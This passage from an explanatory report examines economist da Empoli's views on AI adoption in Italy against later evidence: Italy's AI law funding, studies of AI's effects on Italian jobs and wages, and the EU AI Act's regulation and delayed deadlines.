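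The largest sum is in Article 23, which authorises up to €1 billion of state-backed venture capital, as OECD's *Italy AI Law 132/2025* (2026) notes. Authorisation does not mean the money has been spent, and no fixed share is reserved for AI. A document from the Camera dei deputati describes the investments as risk capital for companies working in AI, cybersecurity, quantum technologies and telecommunications. The ministry's 2019 draft had already mentioned a national innovation fund that also started with €1 billion.

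Venture capital mostly helps companies that build technology. A furniture maker that wants to use AI would benefit only indirectly, by buying from a company the state had backed. IT4LIA's budget also favors development, with only about €30 million set aside for services that help firms adopt AI. On these figures, development has received far more than adoption. The figures exclude general incentives for buying machinery and software, which also support adoption, but the new AI money does not seem to have followed da Empoli's order of priority.

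The law promises training for workers and employers but provides no new money for it. Article 12 creates an observatory at the labour ministry to monitor AI's effects on jobs and promote training. Its members are unpaid, and the ministry must run it with existing resources. Article 19 creates a committee of ministers to coordinate policy on digital and AI skills, again at no extra cost. It also requires the government to approve a national AI strategy at least every two years.

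More was done about schools. In July 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree under the law, covering the powers of the national AI authorities and the use of AI in education and training (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August, with €100 million for training teachers (Italpress, *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA*, 2026). Generative AI will also become part of upper-secondary courses, according to Tecnica della Scuola's *Scuola e Intelligenza Artificiale*. The decree came into force on 23 October 2026, so it has hardly had time to affect teaching.

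Zazoom's *AI Act via libera dal governo* (2026), a summary of the June draft of the decree, also mentions new rules for doctorates and for university courses connected with AI. Da Empoli had asked for a broader change, with some AI taught in courses on unrelated subjects. The spending on teachers is closer to what he wanted, but most of their pupils will not start work for several years, and the firms that cited a lack of skills in 2025 need trained people now.

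## How did he treat the risks of AI and its regulation?

As the book's title suggests, da Empoli's main worry was that Italy would adopt AI too late. Of the harms AI itself might cause, he discussed job losses the most.

### Jobs and tasks

In December 2019 he told Adecco Group that he was "not a catastrophist". He saw a risk of job losses but did not expect the total number of jobs to fall. He worried that workers without new skills might be left out. At the Italian Senate in July 2020 he said he was optimistic because machines mostly replace particular functions rather than whole jobs, and because people and machines can achieve more together than separately. He accepted that jobs built around a replaceable function could suffer, and said his optimism depended on training.

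The distinction between tasks and jobs offers limited reassurance, because software can eliminate jobs even if it automates only some of the tasks in each. Suppose three clerks each spend a third of their time entering invoices, and software takes over that task. Their employer can give all three other work to fill that time, or keep two and divide the remaining work between them. The outcome depends largely on whether the firm has other work for the clerks.

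Da Empoli (2023) discussed AI's effect on jobs in *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro*, his evidence to the labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies. Following the OECD, he wrote that AI displaces some labour, increases demand for labour by raising productivity, and creates new tasks, so its net effect is uncertain. He also cited employers' forecasts from a World Economic Forum survey, in which half of organisations expected AI to create jobs and a quarter expected it to destroy them.

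Da Empoli conceded that people competing against machines would gradually do worse. But he argued that the right comparison is between people helped by machines and either people or machines working alone. This is reassuring only as long as the person adds something the machine lacks.

### What has happened to employment

Total employment in Italy has not fallen. The OECD's *Prospettive dell'occupazione OCSE 2026* (2026) put the employment rate at a record 62.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and unemployment at a record low of 5 per cent in May, although employment growth had slowed. Da Empoli's forecast has held so far, but it has not had a hard test, since only about one in six Italian firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2025. The totals also cannot show how many people would have had jobs without AI.

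Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI comes closer to isolating its effect. In *IA e mercato del lavoro italiano*, a presentation for the public research institute INAPP, Brunetti (2026) studied local labour markets between 2021 and 2024. Higher exposure to AI was associated with an employment rate 0.01 percentage points lower and 0.2 per cent fewer hours per employee. Brunetti does not say how large an increase in exposure these figures refer to, so their importance is hard to judge. The exposure measure compares patents with job descriptions, so it captures what the technology could do rather than what firms use it for. Still, slightly shorter hours and almost no change in employment are roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing parts of jobs.

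The signs are less encouraging in banking, finance and insurance, where Battistoni and Ferri (2025), in *Banche, finanza e assicurazioni*, linked greater exposure to AI with falling employment. Da Empoli had told the senators that banking and finance were well ahead of other Italian sectors in AI, so one might expect job losses to appear there first.

Findings on young workers in other countries are mixed. *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, compared combinations of industry and state. In the fifth most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, found that the age mix within employers shifted but total demand for labour did not fall. Facius and Iacono, in *Labor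 Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no robust evidence that AI had displaced young workers in Norway up to March 2025.

Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell more for junior posts than for senior ones. But the gap opened in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and differences in exposure to remote work accounted for what a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to AI. Even if the American result reflects AI, da Empoli's forecast could still be right, because total employment can grow while first jobs become harder to find.

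Pay may be a bigger problem in Italy than the number of jobs. Brunetti reported preliminary results from a sample of 24,000 firms, in which firms that invested in AI between 2019 and 2021 were later about 3 per cent more productive. Their average labour costs were about 1.6 per cent higher, but this difference was not statistically significant, so workers may have received little of the gain.

In 2023 da Empoli quoted the economist David Autor's suggestion that generative AI might reduce inequality. Brunetti's wage figures slightly support this. Occupations that AI complements paid a premium of 3.2 per cent to high earners and 0.4 per cent to low earners. After 2022 the premium fell by 0.4 percentage points for high earners and rose by 0.1 for low earners, but high earners still received most of the benefit.

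### Soft skills and specialists

In 2019, da Empoli advised favouring soft skills over narrow specialisation because, he said, machines could not do lateral thinking, so it would set people apart. He did not tell young people to give up on degrees.

INAPP researchers have estimated which Italian occupations are most at risk. Ferri and Filosa (2026), in *Lavoro, formazione e IA in Italia*, describe an index built from 52 human abilities, such as speaking clearly or seeing fine detail. Each ability has a score, A, for its exposure to ten uses of AI, including translation and image recognition. For each occupation, the researchers average these scores, weighting them by the level (L) and importance (I) of the ability in that job:

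exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

They then multiply the result by 1 − (θ − θmin), where θ estimates how much AI would complement the worker and θmin is its lowest value. Responsibility for other people, serious consequences of error and more education all raise θ and so lower the estimated risk.

Document clerks have the highest exposure score, at 0.88. Counter staff in banks and insurance companies score 0.74, secretaries 0.72, and butchers, the least exposed, −0.53. Ferri and Filosa conclude that the risks are generally highest in intermediate occupations and the opportunities highest in highly qualified ones. This is evidence against da Empoli's claim if he meant that people with advanced degrees would be replaced, but it fits better if he meant people trained for one narrow routine.

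The index's conclusion is partly built into its formula, which treats education as a form of protection. The ability scores also predate ChatGPT, since they come from a 2021 study by Felten and colleagues.

His warning about workers without new skills also needs qualifying. Many unskilled manual jobs are barely exposed to AI, though they may be more exposed to robots. About half of immigrant workers in Italy are in occupations with low exposure to AI and high exposure to robots.

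The claim about lateral thinking now looks wrong. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI has become much stronger at mathematics since then. Olympiad problems are written to resist routine methods, so a machine probably needs something like lateral thinking to solve them.

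Soft skills may remain valuable for other reasons, such as customers wanting to deal with a person they trust. By December 2023 da Empoli was stressing a more practical skill, telling the deputies that asking AI the right questions mattered much more than being able to code.

### The 2020 white paper

The record of da Empoli's views on regulation starts with the Senate hearing, because neither the publisher's description of the book nor the Adecco Group interview covers the subject. The European Commission's white paper proposed an "ecosystem of trust", with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Da Empoli endorsed this approach and thought the Commission had defined the risks well, but objected to two details.

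One was a provision for exceptional circumstances that let an application count as high-risk even if nobody had classified it that way beforehand. He said this created serious ambiguity and asked for a narrower definition. A firm can hardly plan a product without knowing which rules will apply. But regulators cannot foresee every danger, and in 2020 few people would have listed a general-purpose chatbot as a risky product.

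He also objected to placing much heavier legal duties on products with AI than on similar products without it. He accepted that products with AI needed special care, but thought that too large a difference would discourage innovation, especially in small firms. Compliance costs are harder to recover for firms that sell fewer units. Suppose it costs €20,000 to document and test the AI in a new packaging machine. A manufacturer that sells 1,000 machines can recover the cost by adding €20 to the price of each. A workshop that sells ten would have to add €2,000, and might leave the AI out. Its customers, many of them also small firms, would then have less AI to adopt.

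The opposing argument is that adoption depends on trust, which clear rules help to create. A twelve-person furniture maker cannot test an AI system itself, and may buy one only if it believes that somebody competent has checked it. Istat found that unclear law was the second most common obstacle among Italian firms that had considered AI but not adopted it. That is a reason to make rules clearer rather than fewer, and da Empoli wanted clarity too. The two sides disagree over how heavy the duties should be. He gave the senators no estimate of what these duties would cost a small firm, so his warning about "hyper-regulation" is hard to assess.

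### False fears and real risks

Da Empoli returned to the subject in *L'economia di ChatGPT* (2023), whose subtitle means "Between false fears and real risks". In his interview with Bocconi University, he rejected two popular views, that machines will replace humans with catastrophic results and that AI's errors prove it is trivial. He preferred to ask what generative AI could realistically do.

The risks da Empoli mentions in his evidence to the deputies in December 2023 are disinformation, deepfakes, security, privacy, opaque decisions, unequal access to the technology and the effects on work. He cites the book elsewhere in that document but does not attribute this list to it. The list takes up a few lines, and most of the rest of the document is about jobs and skills.

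The EU's draft AI Act had regulated particular uses of AI, but foundation models, the large models underlying products like ChatGPT, can serve almost any purpose, risky or not. Da Empoli told Bocconi University that if the EU regulated these models too rigidly, it would slow innovation and damage its own companies abroad. Foundation models also exposed a weakness in the approach he had supported in 2020, since sorting uses by risk does not settle what to require of a model with no fixed use.

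Such rules could even help adoption. A small firm that builds a service on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it. Duties on the developer could spare thousands of adopters from trying to check the same thing.

I-Com presented the book on 24 January 2024 with two of the people responsible for the AI Act: Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, and Lucilla Sioli, the European Commission's director for AI. I-Com's notice does not include their views on da Empoli's argument.

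### Is the AI Act a brake?

Rusconi asked da Empoli and Luca Gatto, his co-author on the 2025 guide for firms, whether companies might perceive the Act as a brake. They called this "a real risk" and said perception counts for a lot, especially in firms without legal resources. They also blamed the long text's many ambiguities. The English version of the interview is a machine translation, and it is unclear from it whether they thought the Act really was a brake.

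The EU has since delayed many of the Act's heaviest duties. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

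New prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, as have transparency duties for providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before August.

One change is close to what da Empoli requested in 2020. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the provisional deal reached in May exempted AI in machinery from complying with both the AI Act and the EU's separate machinery rules. That should help Italy's smaller machine makers in particular, if the cost argument is right.

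The delays also make it harder to blame the Act for Europe's lag in AI. High-risk duties that do not yet apply cannot have imposed their full costs, although some firms may have held back in anticipation. A law that applies across the EU also cannot easily explain why Italian firms use AI less than German ones. The La Repubblica headline *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* makes the broader point that the Act is not to blame for Europe trailing the United States and China.

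Epifani, the president of an Italian foundation for digital sustainability, took a position between the two in an interview with Feleppa (*AI Act, Epifani*, 2026). He approved of the safeguards on transparency and high-risk uses but complained that the EU produced too many rules and too little investment. He saw the industrial gap with the United States and China as the real problem. Da Empoli had likewise asked for both investment and rules in 2020.

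### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

The available sources do not show whether the 2019 book discusses AI escaping human control or people using it to cause a catastrophe. The publisher's description is about competitiveness and adoption, and da Empoli's remark about not being a catastrophist concerned jobs. A short description can easily leave out a topic that the book covers, so the omission is not evidence of his opinion.

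His later statements do not fill the gap. In 2023 he mentioned two forms of misuse to the deputies, disinformation and deepfakes, but did not describe them as potentially catastrophic. In the Bocconi University interview he dismissed the idea of a catastrophe in which machines replace humans, but did not say whether he meant only at work.
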